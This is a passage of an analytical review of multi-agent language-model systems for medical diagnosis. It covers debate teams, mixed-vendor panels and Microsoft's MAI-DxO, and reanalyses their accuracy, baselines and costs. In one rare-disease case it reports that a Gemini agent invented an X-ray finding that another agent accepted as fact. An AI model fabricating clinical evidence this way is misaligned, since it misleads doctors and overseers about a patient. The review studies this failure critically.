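| Independent specialists with a chairman | 4 | 49.8% | 150.5 |
| Forced debate | 4 | 27.3% | 82.5 |

The hierarchy's lead of 1.5 points over the single agent equals four and a half cases. Nine answers improving from wrong to nearly right could produce that lead without one more exact diagnosis. The hierarchy leads the chairman's team by half a case. If two methods disagree on a tenth of the cases, a study of this size can reliably detect only gains of about five points or more, so Almasoud's description of the hierarchy as a "modest but consistent improvement" is stronger than the data justify.

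The baseline was also easy to beat. Chain-of-thought prompting alone added eight points to GPT-4's direct answers on these cases. It would probably add less to GPT-5.1, but a gain of only a point and a half would match the hierarchy. Almasoud tested neither chain-of-thought prompting nor a vote among three or four answers from the single agent. He acknowledges that a gain of less than two points may not justify the extra computation for general screening.

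GPT-5.1 marked its own answers. Almasoud argues that any bias would be the same for all four arrangements, which is reasonable but hard to verify with differences this small. If GPT-5.1 marked one arrangement's wording slightly more leniently, that arrangement's score could easily change by nine half-credits.

GPT-5.1 alone scored well above MAC with GPT-4, although the scores are not strictly comparable because of the half credit. Some of the gain may also come from memorization, since the cases come from published reports and Chen and colleagues put the whole set online, so GPT-5.1 may have been trained on them. Still, the newer model seems to have improved scores far more than any of the team arrangements did with GPT-5.1.

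### Why the forced debate failed

The debate lost 21.2 points compared with the single agent, the equivalent of 64 cases. Chance cannot explain a drop of that size.

Almasoud read the transcripts and describes two ways the debate went wrong. When the proposer had the right disease, the critic still had to object, and often persuaded the judge with a plausible but irrelevant alternative. When the proposer was wrong and the critic spotted the right disease, the proposer defended its first answer and the judge often sided with it. The debate fell furthest behind the single agent on easy cases such as allergic diseases, where the single agent had a perfect score of 10 and the debate scored 4.

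The judge's limited input may have made this worse. In the printed protocol, the critic receives the patient's case, but the judge receives only the proposal, the critique and the rebuttal. If Almasoud ran it that way, the judge could not check claims against the patient's findings and had to decide which agent argued better. The chairman in the collaborative team did see the case.

The result is a reason to avoid forcing a critic to object, more than a reason to avoid debate in general. Almasoud's critic had almost the same job that Lee and colleagues proposed to counter groupthink in their hospital-note team. A critic allowed to answer "I have no serious objection" might do much less harm, but Almasoud did not test one.

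### What the reasoning gap measures

Almasoud also wanted to separate cases in which a team never considered the correct disease from cases in which it did but chose another. For each team, a program searched the agents' messages for the name of the correct disease. The "reasoning recall" is the share of cases in which the name appeared, and the "reasoning gap" is that share minus the diagnostic score.

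| Team | Reasoning recall | Score | Reasoning gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 54.0% | 50.0% | 4.0 |
| Independent specialists with a chairman | 51.3% | 49.8% | 1.5 |
| Forced debate | 44.0% | 27.3% | 16.7 |

The single agent has no reasoning gap because it writes only its final answer.

The idea is useful, but the two numbers come from different scales. The score accepts synonyms and gives half credit for near misses, while the search does neither. Almasoud's example of a synonym is Stein-Leventhal syndrome for polycystic ovary syndrome. If a team used only one of these names and the answer key used the other, the team could earn full marks for the diagnosis and still be counted as never having considered it. Such a case lowers the gap and can cancel out another in which the team rejected the right disease. The chairman's gap of 1.5 points is therefore poor evidence for Almasoud's conclusion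 that the chairman rarely overruled the specialists.

For the same reason, the 16.7-point gap probably understates how much the debate lowered the score. The proposer's first step is nearly the same task as the single agent's, so its first answers probably scored about 48%, and the debate would have lowered that by about 21 points. Scoring the proposer's first answer and the judge's last one by the same rubric would measure the drop more cleanly.

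### Thirty-three groups of about nine patients

Almasoud breaks the scores down by disease category and concludes that a supervisor should pick a different arrangement for each type of case. His main example is respiratory disease, where the single agent scored 1.43 out of 10, the hierarchy 0.71 and the chairman's team 5.00. He attributes the team's higher score to its ability to combine overlapping symptoms.

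With 302 cases in 33 categories, the average group has nine patients. The respiratory scores fit a group of seven, in which the single agent earned 10 points in total and the chairman's team earned 35, a difference equivalent to two and a half cases. Almasoud stresses that all three teams, even the debate, beat the single agent on bone diseases and thoracic surgery. The debate's lead seems to have been one case in 13 for bone diseases and one and a half in eight for thoracic surgery.

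Across all 33 categories, the hierarchy scored higher than the single agent in 12, lower in 11 and the same in 10. Two equally good methods would produce a very similar pattern, so a hospital that chose between them on this basis would mostly be following chance.

### Teams from three companies

In all these teams, one model fills every role. A team could instead use models from different companies, whose gaps in knowledge may differ. Sorich, Mangoni and colleagues tried this in *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models* (2024), using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 48 short patient descriptions. Each model reasoned step by step, then read the other two models' analyses and could change its answer. A fourth model, Llama 3.1 405B, then identified the majority view.

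The team put the right diagnosis first in 47 of the 48 cases, compared with 46 for Claude, its best member, working alone, 45 for GPT-4o and 34 for Gemini. On triage, deciding how urgently the patient needed care, the team was right in 44 cases and Claude in 45. The cases were too easy to show much difference between the team and Claude, but Gemini's weak first choices did not reduce the team's accuracy.

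*Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang, Kim and Rajpurkar, March 2026) is a larger test on harder cases. It used three 2025 models, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a version of MAC with three doctor agents. Every doctor got the same general instructions, with no specialties, so that only the choice of models would vary. A one-company team used the same model for all three doctors, and the mixed team used one model from each company. The supervisor was always o4-mini in the main experiments.

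Three of the four test sets come from RareBench, a collection of rare-disease cases. The input is often just a list of findings, and the answer is a ranked list of ten diseases. The prompt that opens these discussions asks for step-by-step thinking. The single models probably received it too, which would make them chain-of-thought baselines. The fourth set, DiagnosisArena, contains difficult case reports from leading medical journals, and the answer is a list of five diseases. Yuan and colleagues used only the 165 reports from 2024 to reduce the risk that the models had seen them in training. But all three models were released in 2025, so some of the reports may still have been in their training data.

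The table converts the published percentages into numbers of patients for whom the right disease was first on the list. (The percentages for LIRICAL fit 367 cases, three fewer than the set contains.)

| Test set | Cases | o4-mini alone | Gemini alone | Claude alone | Best one-company team | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 40 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| HMS | 88 | 38 | 42 | 35 | 42 | 45 |
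| LIRICAL | 367 | 105 | 133 | 108 | 124 | 131 |
| DiagnosisArena | 165 | 53 | 33 | 32 | 59 | 60 |

A team of identical models sometimes did worse than the model alone. A team of three Gemini agents got 124 LIRICAL cases right, nine fewer than a single Gemini. On HMS, Gemini alone included the right disease in its list of ten for 62 patients, while the Gemini team did so for 52. Yuan and colleagues suggest that similar agents reinforce each other's mistakes and abandon a correct first diagnosis.

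### Does the mixed team beat its best member?

On the three RareBench sets together, the mixed team put the right disease first in 192 cases and Gemini alone in 187. (The paper reports combined scores of 39.3% and 37.6%, but its scores for the separate sets give 38.8% and 37.8%.) Gemini was ahead on LIRICAL, by far the largest set. On DiagnosisArena, the mixed team beat its best member, o4-mini, by seven cases and the o4-mini team by one. Leads this small could be due to chance.

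The mixed team is the better choice when nobody knows in advance which model will be best. Gemini was the strongest member on rare diseases but was right in only 20% of the DiagnosisArena cases. Over all four sets, the mixed team got 252 first diagnoses right, compared with 220 for Gemini, 200 for o4-mini and 176 for Claude. A hospital that could first test each model on its own patients would gain less from mixing them.

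The mixed team also included the right disease in its list of ten more often. On RareBench, it did so for 304 patients, compared with 279 for Gemini, the best single model. This lead of five percentage points is harder to attribute to chance. It would be more useful to a doctor who wants a list of possibilities to investigate than to someone who wants one answer.

Yuan and colleagues explain this lead by comparing which cases each system solved. They use the Jaccard index, which is the number of cases two systems both solved divided by the number at least one solved. It is 1 when both solved exactly the same cases and 0 when they solved none in common.

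On MME, the index was 0.75 for the Gemini and Claude teams, but only 0.27 for the o4-mini and Gemini teams and 0.23 for the o4-mini and Claude teams. The Gemini team listed the right disease for 19 patients and the Claude team for 23, and 18 of these patients were the same. The o4-mini team listed it for only 14, but each of the other teams missed seven of those. A model that is weaker overall can still contribute diagnoses that stronger models miss.

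The researchers then counted "rescues", cases that only the mixed team solved, and losses, cases that only the baseline solved. They report that on MME, compared with the strongest single model, the mixed team rescued 22.5% of cases and lost none. That would be nine rescues, and since the mixed team solved 26 cases, the baseline must have solved 17. Claude solved 17, but Gemini solved 19, so the net gain over Gemini was seven cases. On the other three sets, the mixed team lost between 6.8% and 14.1% of all cases but rescued more.

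### The supervisor is a member too

In the main experiments, o4-mini supervised every team and wrote its final list. The Gemini "one-company" team was therefore three Gemini doctors and an o4-mini supervisor, which was prompted to evaluate the doctors' suggestions as a medical expert. The results on DiagnosisArena suggest that the choice of supervisor affected the teams' scores. Gemini alone got 33 cases right and Claude alone got 32, but their teams got 56 and 54, close to the 53 that o4-mini got alone.

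The supervisor may have supplied medical knowledge that the doctors lacked. Or the judge may have favored the supervisor's lists because both were o4-mini. On DiagnosisArena, o4-mini wrote the lists for every system except the two that scored lowest. But a general preference for o4-mini's wording can't fully explain the results, since Gemini alone beat o4-mini alone on all three RareBench sets under the same judge.

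Yuan and colleagues tested both concerns, but only on RareBench. Their second judge was BioLORD, a program that matches each predicted disease to the most similar name in standard disease catalogues. It was much stricter, mainly because a disease can have both a genetic and a descriptive name, but it still marked more of the mixed team's first diagnoses correct than Gemini's (114 versus 106).

They also changed the supervisor on the 40 MME cases. The o4-mini doctors got 6 cases right under an o4-mini supervisor and 13 under Gemini, so the supervisor clearly mattered. The mixed team got 16 right under o4-mini, 16 under Gemini and 17 under Claude. Under the same supervisors, the best team of doctors from a single company got 14, 13 and 11. These results are the paper's best evidence that the mix of doctors itself helped, although all the comparisons use the same 40 patients.

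On HMS, a doctor also reviewed every system's answers by hand. Yuan and colleagues had noticed that teams often gave a more specific diagnosis than the answer key and that the o4-mini judge then marked it wrong. For one patient, the key listed primary Sjögren's syndrome, an autoimmune disease, and the models added that it was turning into a lymphoma. The doctor accepted this because the patient had night sweats. Such corrections may be fair, but they would mainly help systems that give the most specific answers. The other sets had no such review.

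### One diagnosis found and one lost

The paper excerpts the discussion of one successful case. The input was only three findings: Pierre Robin sequence (a small lower jaw, a tongue that falls back, and a cleft palate), a high palate and an abnormally shaped chest. The correct diagnosis was cerebrocostomandibular syndrome, a very rare condition that combines these facial features with gaps in the ribs. On their own, Gemini and Claude each ranked it seventh, and o4-mini missed it. The Gemini team ranked it third and the Claude team ranked it sixth, but the o4-mini team missed it in every round.

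In the mixed team, the o4-mini doctor spoke first and left the syndrome off its list. The Gemini doctor argued that the abnormal chest was the most specific clue and put the syndrome third, and the Claude doctor did the same. The supervisor then ranked the candidate diseases by how central a chest defect is to each. On its second turn, the o4-mini doctor followed this ranking and moved the syndrome to first place, where it stayed.

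Up to this point, the discussion worked as its designers hoped. But in the next message, the Gemini doctor welcomed a "pivotal finding" of "multiple posterior rib gaps", which does not appear in the case as the supervisor presented it. Gemini had earlier mentioned rib gaps as a typical sign of the syndrome. It now treated them as something seen on this patient's X-ray and used them to rule out most of the other diseases. The Claude doctor called the detail "game-changing". The team had the right answer, but its confidence rested partly on evidence that one agent had made up and another had accepted without checking. When the leading diagnosis is wrong, the same process could make it look certain.

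In the second case, by contrast, the mixed team did worse than o4-mini alone. A patient had stretch marks, high levels of uric acid and blood fats, and signs of kidney damage. The correct diagnosis was focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a scarring of the kidney's filters. Working alone, o4-mini ranked it first, and so did a team of three o4-mini doctors in every round. In the mixed team, the o4-mini doctor again began with the right diagnosis. Gemini moved it down to sixth and Claude dropped it, since both favoured hormonal or metabolic diseases that would also explain the stretch marks and blood fats. By its second turn, the o4-mini doctor had dropped it too, and the final list did not include it. Yuan and colleagues call this a "consensus trap" and recommend that such systems warn users when the agents strongly disagree.

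### Combining the lists without a conversation

The experiments don't show whether the three models needed to talk to each other. The mixed team's list could have wider coverage simply because three models contributed suggestions. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined models from five companies without any discussion between them. They gave 2,133 patient descriptions to Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B, and asked each for five ranked diagnoses. A program converted the answers to standard medical codes so that different names for the same disease counted as one diagnosis.

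A formula then merged the lists. It gives a diagnosis 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and multiplies each model's points by a weight based on that model's accuracy on a separate group of cases. Suppose three equally weighted models rank endocarditis first, second and third for the patient with the heart murmur. It earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83 points. Glomerulonephritis, which one model ranks first, another ranks second and the third doesn't list, earns 1.5, so endocarditis heads the merged list.

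The merged list of all five models included the right diagnosis in its top five clearly more often than any single model did, but put it first only about as often as the best model. The pattern was similar on RareBench, where Yuan and colleagues' team had a large lead for lists of ten and a small one for first diagnoses. The comparison is loose because Zöller and colleagues used older models and more common diseases. But the formula needs only one answer from each model, and it involves no discussion in which one agent could persuade another to drop a correct diagnosis. Yuan and colleagues did not try merging their three models' separate lists this way, which would have shown how much of the mixed team's gain depended on discussion.

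## Microsoft's panel of five virtual doctors

The agents in the rare-disease studies all read a finished description of the patient. Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has to collect the facts itself, step by step, so a team might request information that a single model would have skipped. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft presented it in a preprint in June 2025, mainly with OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) as the underlying model. The final paper appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, and its main results use GPT-5 (August 2025).

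Most of the coverage compared the system with doctors. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described it as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The system named the right disease in about 83% of them, while doctors did so in 36% with textbooks and the internet and 22% without. But *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (Antipov, 2026) points out that GPT-5 alone got 78.9%. The panel beat the doctors with references by about 47 percentage points, of which the model alone accounts for about 43 and the panel for about four.

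### One model in five roles

A single language model plays all five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, with a probability for each, and updates it after every new finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best tell those diseases apart. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could prove it wrong. Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper tests when they would be just as informative, and can veto expensive ones that would reveal little. Dr. Checklist makes sure the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

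The five doctors divide the work by step of diagnosis, whereas Lee and colleagues' team divided it by medical specialty. For the endocarditis patient, Dr. Hypothesis might first rank kidney inflammation as the most likely diagnosis. Dr. Challenger would object that it doesn't explain the murmur, and Dr. Test-Chooser would order blood cultures.

The panel discusses the case again before each step of the work-up. In the budgeted version, a separate model call estimates each test's cost and keeps a running total, and the panel can cancel tests after seeing the price.

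The panel may not be a team in the same sense as the other systems. Nori and colleagues print a transcript in which all the doctors' remarks appear in one message, with a line or two for each. In one round, Dr. Stewardship says only that the tests are cheap, few and not duplicates, and so approved. The researchers describe the budget tracker as a separate model call but do not describe the five roles that way. The model may therefore write the entire debate in a single reply, though the transcript could also be a summary of a longer exchange. If it is a single reply, the basic version of MAI-DxO is closer to one agent with a carefully designed prompt than to several agents reading each other's answers.

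### A patient revealed one answer at a time

The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) uses 304 consecutive cases from a teaching series, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. The journal selects cases for the series because they are difficult and instructive. One opens with a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and has not improved on antibiotics. A model called the gatekeeper (o4-mini in the preprint) holds the case file and refuses vague requests. A system that asks for "blood work" gets no results until it names a test.

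Doctors and models often requested tests that the original patient never had. At first the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but whoever had asked could infer from this that they were on the wrong track. The researchers then had the gatekeeper make up a result consistent with the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers, real and invented, found problems in eight and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

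The gatekeeper has access to the correct diagnosis when it invents a test result. In the printed transcript, a 63-year-old woman has breathlessness and thickened tissue around her heart and kidneys. The panel suspects Erdheim–Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the tissues, and describes what a biopsy would show if she had it. The gatekeeper then invents a biopsy result that closely matches this description, along with leg X-rays that also fit the disease. Real biopsies are often less clear. A single model that ordered the same biopsy would get the same help, but a gatekeeper that always gives clear results would favor a system that is better at choosing the decisive test.

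A visit costs $300 however many questions the system asks, and tests cost what one large American health system charged in 2023. This pricing affects the cost results because it makes asking first and testing later cheap, although the same is true in most clinics.

Every patient in these cases has a disease, so the test cannot measure how often a system would diagnose one in a healthy person. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and say they don't know whether gains on such hard cases carry over to everyday medicine.

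### The panel against the same model

The next table gives the o3 figures from the preprint and the GPT-5 figures reported by Antipov and by a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). The numbers of cases are calculated from the percentages.

| Backbone model and method | Right diagnoses | Cases out of 304 | Average cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | 239 | $7,850 |
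| o3, one panel | 81.9% | 249 | $4,735 |
| o3, one panel with a budget | 79.9% | 243 | $2,396 |
| o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | 260 | $7,184 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | 240 | $8,409 |
| GPT-5, one panel | 83.2% | 253 | $5,430 |
| GPT-5, one panel with a budget | 80.9% | 246 | $2,241 |
| GPT-5, one panel with a tighter budget | 79.6% | 242 | $1,303 |

One panel got ten more cases right than a single model when both used o3, and 13 more when both used GPT-5. Nori and colleagues found that the o3 gain was not statistically significant. The GPT-5 gain would be significant by McNemar's test if the panel and the single model disagreed on no more than 43 cases, or 14% of the total. They may well have disagreed on about that many, since they investigate cases differently and often see different test results, so the result is borderline. Seeing a gain with both models strengthens the evidence,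 but the two results are not independent because the cases and the panel's design were largely the same.

The scoring adds some uncertainty too. In the preprint, the model judge was o3, and Microsoft's physicians checked its scoring of 112 diagnoses, half from the most accurate version of the panel and half from human doctors. They disagreed with it on five and thought it was too strict in four of those. An error rate of about 4% is as large as the panel's gain. The physicians did not check any answers from a model working alone, so it is unclear whether the judge was equally strict with the panel and the single model.

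The panel helped weaker models much more. In the preprint, it raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies, and the gains were significant for every model tested except o3 and o4-mini. The researchers think an explicit list of candidate diseases and a rule for choosing tests make up for skills that weaker models lack. OpenAI's reasoning models had less room to improve because they already scored high without the panel.

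Changing the model could matter far more than adding the panel. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 49.3% alone, about 29 points less than o3. But GPT-5 alone got only one more case right than o3 alone, and the benchmark may have changed slightly between the preprint and the *Science* paper, so a difference of one case is weak evidence. Still, using a newer model did not by itself raise the score, and adding the panel seems to have raised it a little.

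### How strong was the baseline?

Physicians helped design the panel. The researchers developed it on 248 of the 304 cases and kept the 56 most recent hidden until the design was final. The panel kept its advantage on the hidden cases. Lee and colleagues had no hidden set.

The single model got one short prompt, which describes it as a diagnostic assistant, shows how to format questions and tests, and includes the instruction "Make sure to ask for enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis." The prompt doesn't include an instruction to reason step by step, but this hardly matters for o3 or GPT-5 because both reason without being told to. It also has no instructions about cost, which matters more because the panel has a role devoted to cost and a limit of three tests per round. The single model had no limit on tests.

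Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that Microsoft's chart of the newer results also compares the panel with models given a baseline prompt. The preprint's comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the five roles from the effect of their instructions. Nori and colleagues did not test a fairer baseline, such as a single model told to keep a ranked list of three diseases, look for evidence against the first, ask questions before ordering tests and prefer cheap tests. If the five doctors do all speak in one reply, that baseline and MAI-DxO would differ mostly in style.

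### Lower test costs

The savings are larger and more consistent than the gains in accuracy. One panel cut the average cost by 40% with o3 and by 35% with GPT-5. With the tighter budget, GPT-5's panel spent $1,303 per patient, about 85% less than GPT-5 alone, and got two more cases right. For a hospital, the same accuracy at a sixth of the price might be more valuable than another 13 correct diagnoses in 304 cases. The panel's extra model calls barely affect the savings, since Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about 15 cents per case.

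With GPT-5, the panel diagnosed 11 fewer cases correctly under the tighter budget than with unlimited spending, which erased nearly all of its lead over the single model. Microsoft's panel can therefore be somewhat more accurate than GPT-5 alone at about two thirds of the cost, or about as accurate at a small fraction of the cost.

Changing the panel's procedure slightly, while keeping the same five roles, also saved money. On the 56 hidden cases, the researchers compared a panel that could send several questions or tests at once with one that had to send them one at a time, waiting for each result before ordering the next test. Both got 47 cases right, but the second spent $3,991 per patient instead of $5,084, a saving of 21%. This makes it more likely that instructions alone could also have saved much of the money with a single model.

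The doctors in the *Science* study who could look things up spent $4,725, less than the unlimited panel with GPT-5. Antipov concludes that the results do not support the claim that AI always diagnoses more cheaply. All these amounts are estimates from a price list and leave out the pain, risk and delay of a biopsy or scan.

### Scurvy and hand sanitizer

The *Science* paper illustrates the panel's advantage with a patient who had been falling for months. As 凤凰网 recounts the case, the patient had weak legs and bleeding gums, bruised easily and was losing teeth. Working alone, GPT-5 focused on the nerves, including those that control functions such as blood pressure. It ordered a series of tests and wrongly attributed the symptoms to a combination of causes.

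The panel connected the problems with the patient's gums and teeth to a gastric bypass, which can reduce nutrient absorption, and a diet with hardly any fruit. It suspected scurvy, a lack of vitamin C, and ordered a blood test for the vitamin, which confirmed the diagnosis. The body needs vitamin C to make collagen, so a severe lack weakens the gums and small blood vessels and can also cause pain and weakness in the legs.

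The preprint describes a similar case of a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 settled on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In the panel's first round, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility that the patient had been poisoned by something found in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A blood test then confirmed the diagnosis, bringing the total cost to $795.

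These cases show that the panel can work as its designers intended. In the second case, the benefit came from new information. Nori and colleagues also read other cases in which the panel and o3 disagreed. They found that o3 alone tended to stick to its first impression, while the panel looked for evidence against its own.

But one case cannot show how often this happens. If GPT-5 and its panel disagreed on 43 cases, the panel alone was right in 28 and GPT-5 alone in 15, and a critic could have picked any of those 15 to illustrate the opposite. One run also doesn't establish that GPT-5 would usually miss the scurvy, since it might have asked about the patient's diet on a second attempt. Running each method ten times on this patient would be an inexpensive way to find out.

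It is also hard to tell which role contributes most to the panel's results, because the preprint has no experiment that removes the roles one at a time. 凤凰网 calls Dr. Challenger crucial, but in the hand-sanitizer case Dr. Hypothesis came up with the decisive idea before there was anything to challenge. Dr. Challenger seems harmless here, unlike the critic in Almasoud's forced debate, perhaps because it can propose a test, whereas Almasoud's critic could only argue.

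### Several panels combined

The preprint's highest score, 85.5%, comes from a system in which several panels work on the same patient independently and another panel chooses among their diagnoses. This system diagnosed 21 more cases correctly than o3 alone, a significant gain, and 11 more than a single panel, so roughly half of the improvement over o3 came from running the panel several times.

No comparison tested this version against a single model using the same amount of compute. Running o3 several times independently and applying the same final step might have helped as much, since combining independent answers helped single models in the earlier studies.

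The combined version also loses nearly all the savings. Its cost covers every test any panel ordered, counting duplicates once, and comes to $7,184, only 8% less than o3 alone. The preprint's abstract gives both the 85.5% accuracy and a 70% cost reduction from o3, but no version achieved both, and the reduction belongs to the budgeted single panel, which scored 79.9%. The 83% in the 2026 headlines is the score of a single panel with no budget.

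### Emergency patients

Teaching cases are unusual, so the *Science* paper adds 325 cases of patients admitted through the emergency department. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes these as more typical. The panel was right in 80.3% of them and doctors in 46.8%. Doctors with references had scored about 11 points lower on the journal cases, and the panel's lead narrowed from 47 points on those cases to 33 on the emergency admissions.

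Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the panel had limited gains over the model alone on emergency cases. This makes sense if the panel mainly helps by keeping a model from settling too early on an obvious explanation, because in ordinary patients the obvious explanation is usually right. These emergency cases are probably a better guide to what a hospital would gain by adding the panel to a model it already uses.

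### The criticism and the hospital study

Several commentators objected that the headline credits the panel for the model's performance. The physician Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, wrote that the gains come largely from the underlying models and less from how the system coordinates them. Сизов, drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, makes the same point from the study's own data and adds that the best results came from GPT-5 and the newer GPT-5.5. The figures support this criticism on accuracy, but the commentators overlook cost. GPT-5 alone was the most expensive method in the table, and the panel was cheaper because of something Microsoft added to the model, whether the panel's roles or its instructions.

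The comparison with doctors also has weaknesses. The doctors were general practitioners, hospital generalists and emergency doctors, and each worked alone. A hospital would normally refer such difficult cases to specialists or a team.

Microsoft does not seem to have replied to the point about the underlying models. Dominic King, its vice-president for health AI, told TechCrunch that the biggest problem in health care is the growing gap between demand for medical expertise and its supply. That is a reason to want medical AI, but GPT-5 alone would also help with the shortage. A more relevant defence in the preprint is that MAI-DxO works with models from many companies, so a hospital would not have to depend on any one company or rebuild its system after each new release.

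The *Science* paper's 15 authors all work for Microsoft and own shares in it, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently replicated the results. Others may soon be able to try, because Microsoft will give researchers the benchmark's scoring code and its method of estimating costs, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. An outside group could then test a single model told to keep costs down.

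Microsoft next plans to test MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital whose records Lee and Bedi and their colleagues used. Patients will receive their normal care and also answer MAI-DxO's questions, and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones. 凤凰网 reports that one aim is to see whether it can help decide which emergency patients need attention first. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft has given no start date. The study should show how well the system handles patients who forget things, answer vaguely or turn out to have nothing serious. But the announced plan compares the panel only with doctors, so researchers will not learn whether the hospital needs a panel rather than a single model unless they also have GPT-5 or its successor question patients by itself.

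## Gains reported by the designers of new team systems

Most teams of medical agents, like Microsoft's panel, first appear in a paper by their designers, who report that the team beats a single model. These papers contain the best evidence for teams, including some gains of more than ten points that are too large to be chance. But designers often give the team other advantages, such as a search engine, a memory of old cases or a fixed format for evidence.

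Designers of later teams have used two early systems as baselines. In *MedAgents* (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2023), agents playing different specialists discuss a question over several rounds. The paper reported the best zero-shot results of its time on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. *MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) rates the difficulty of each question, then gives easy questions to a single agent and hard ones to a group. It outperformed earlier single-model and team methods on seven of ten medical benchmarks, according to *Tree-of-Reasoning* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025).

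### Four doctors and a tree of evidence

Peng and colleagues' system, published in August 2025, has one agent for each kind of hospital data. An agent acting as an outpatient doctor reads the history and examination, and three other agents read the laboratory results, the scan reports and the pathology reports. Each agent writes its conclusions as a tree, with a diagnosis at the top, the reasoning for it below, and the findings that support the reasoning at the bottom. When the trees conflict, the agents discuss them for up to two rounds and revise them. The agents can also search PubMed, medical textbooks, Wikipedia and a clinical reference called StatPearls.

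The researchers tested the system on 952 inpatients from one large public hospital. Many had several diseases, which it had to pick out of a list that also contained other diseases from the same department. All the methods in the table used DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024 that does not reason at length unless prompted to. MMA is an earlier agent team built by several of the same researchers.

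| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 89.01% | 31.59% | 46.63% |
| Chain of thought | 90.32% | 34.04% | 49.45% |
| MMA | 94.23% | 35.68% | 51.76% |
| Tree-of-Reasoning | 95.70% | 46.60% | 62.68% |
| The same, without looking things up | 93.07% | 44.21% | 59.94% |
| The same, without discussion | 90.33% | 41.84% | 57.19% |
| The same, without the evidence tree | 84.87% | 36.52% | 51.07% |
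| The same, with only two agents | 90.12% | 33.98% | 49.35% |

The team led chain of thought by 13 points, one of the largest margins in this literature, mostly because it found more of each patient's diseases. Its precision was also higher, so it did not simply list more diseases. Unlike the single model, the team could look things up, but this explains little of the gap, because the team still led by more than ten points without that ability.

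The evidence tree mattered much more. Without it, four agents exchanging ordinary prose scored less than two points above chain of thought. But the tree does not seem to have been enough by itself. In the two-agent version, the outpatient doctor agent also read the scan and pathology reports, and the system scored no better than chain of thought. Adding a separate agent for the scans raised the score from 49.35% to 60.58%. As in Wu and colleagues' headache study, the large gain appeared only when the researchers both divided the work and gave each agent more structure.

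One patient shows how this could happen. A 76-year-old woman had found a lump in her breast. The correct list of diagnoses had six entries, including breast cancer, thyroid cancer and lung nodules. The team found all six, but chain of thought missed the thyroid cancer and the lung nodules, two diagnoses that depended heavily on scans.

Nobody has tested a single model that writes an evidence tree, going through the history, laboratory results, scans and pathology in turn and listing the evidence for each disease. Peng and colleagues report a version with one agent, but its precision, recall and F1 match the plain model's to two decimal places, so it was probably the plain model without the tree.

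All the methods also answered "yes" sparingly and found fewer than half of the diseases. If the list had held equal numbers of right and wrong diseases, answering "yes" to every one would have given an F1 of about 67%, higher than the best team's. As with the hospital notes, a lower threshold for "yes" might have raised the single model's F1.

### Changing the case to test a diagnosis

The system that You and colleagues published in March 2026 borrows a technique from medical teaching, in which an instructor asks how the diagnosis would change if a finding were absent. One agent recruits up to five specialists, and another proposes three possible diagnoses. Each specialist then edits the case. For the endocarditis patient, the cardiologist agent might replace the new murmur with normal heart sounds and diagnose the edited case. If the model gave endocarditis a probability of 0.90 before the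 edit, and its leading diagnosis after the edit has a probability of only 0.35, the "counterfactual probability gap" is 0.55, which suggests that the murmur was important evidence.

The specialists discuss the edits with the largest effects until three quarters of them agree. If they don't reach agreement, a judge agent must pick one of the original three diagnoses, so the team cannot identify a disease missing from that list.

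You et al. tested seven models on three sets of cases: emergency patients with abdominal pain, published case reports, and general emergency patients. The table shows the average accuracy over the three sets. The middle column gives the best result of five ways of prompting a single model, such as showing it worked examples or taking a vote among three answers.

| Model | Zero-shot chain of thought | Best single-model method | Team |
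|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8% | 35.4% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.6% | 38.7% | 40.2% |
| m1-7b-23k | 34.6% | 35.2% | 36.8% |
| MedReason-8B | 24.4% | 27.3% | 31.5% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4b | 34.5% | 36.5% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.7% | 51.1% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.5% | 52.0% | 62.1% |

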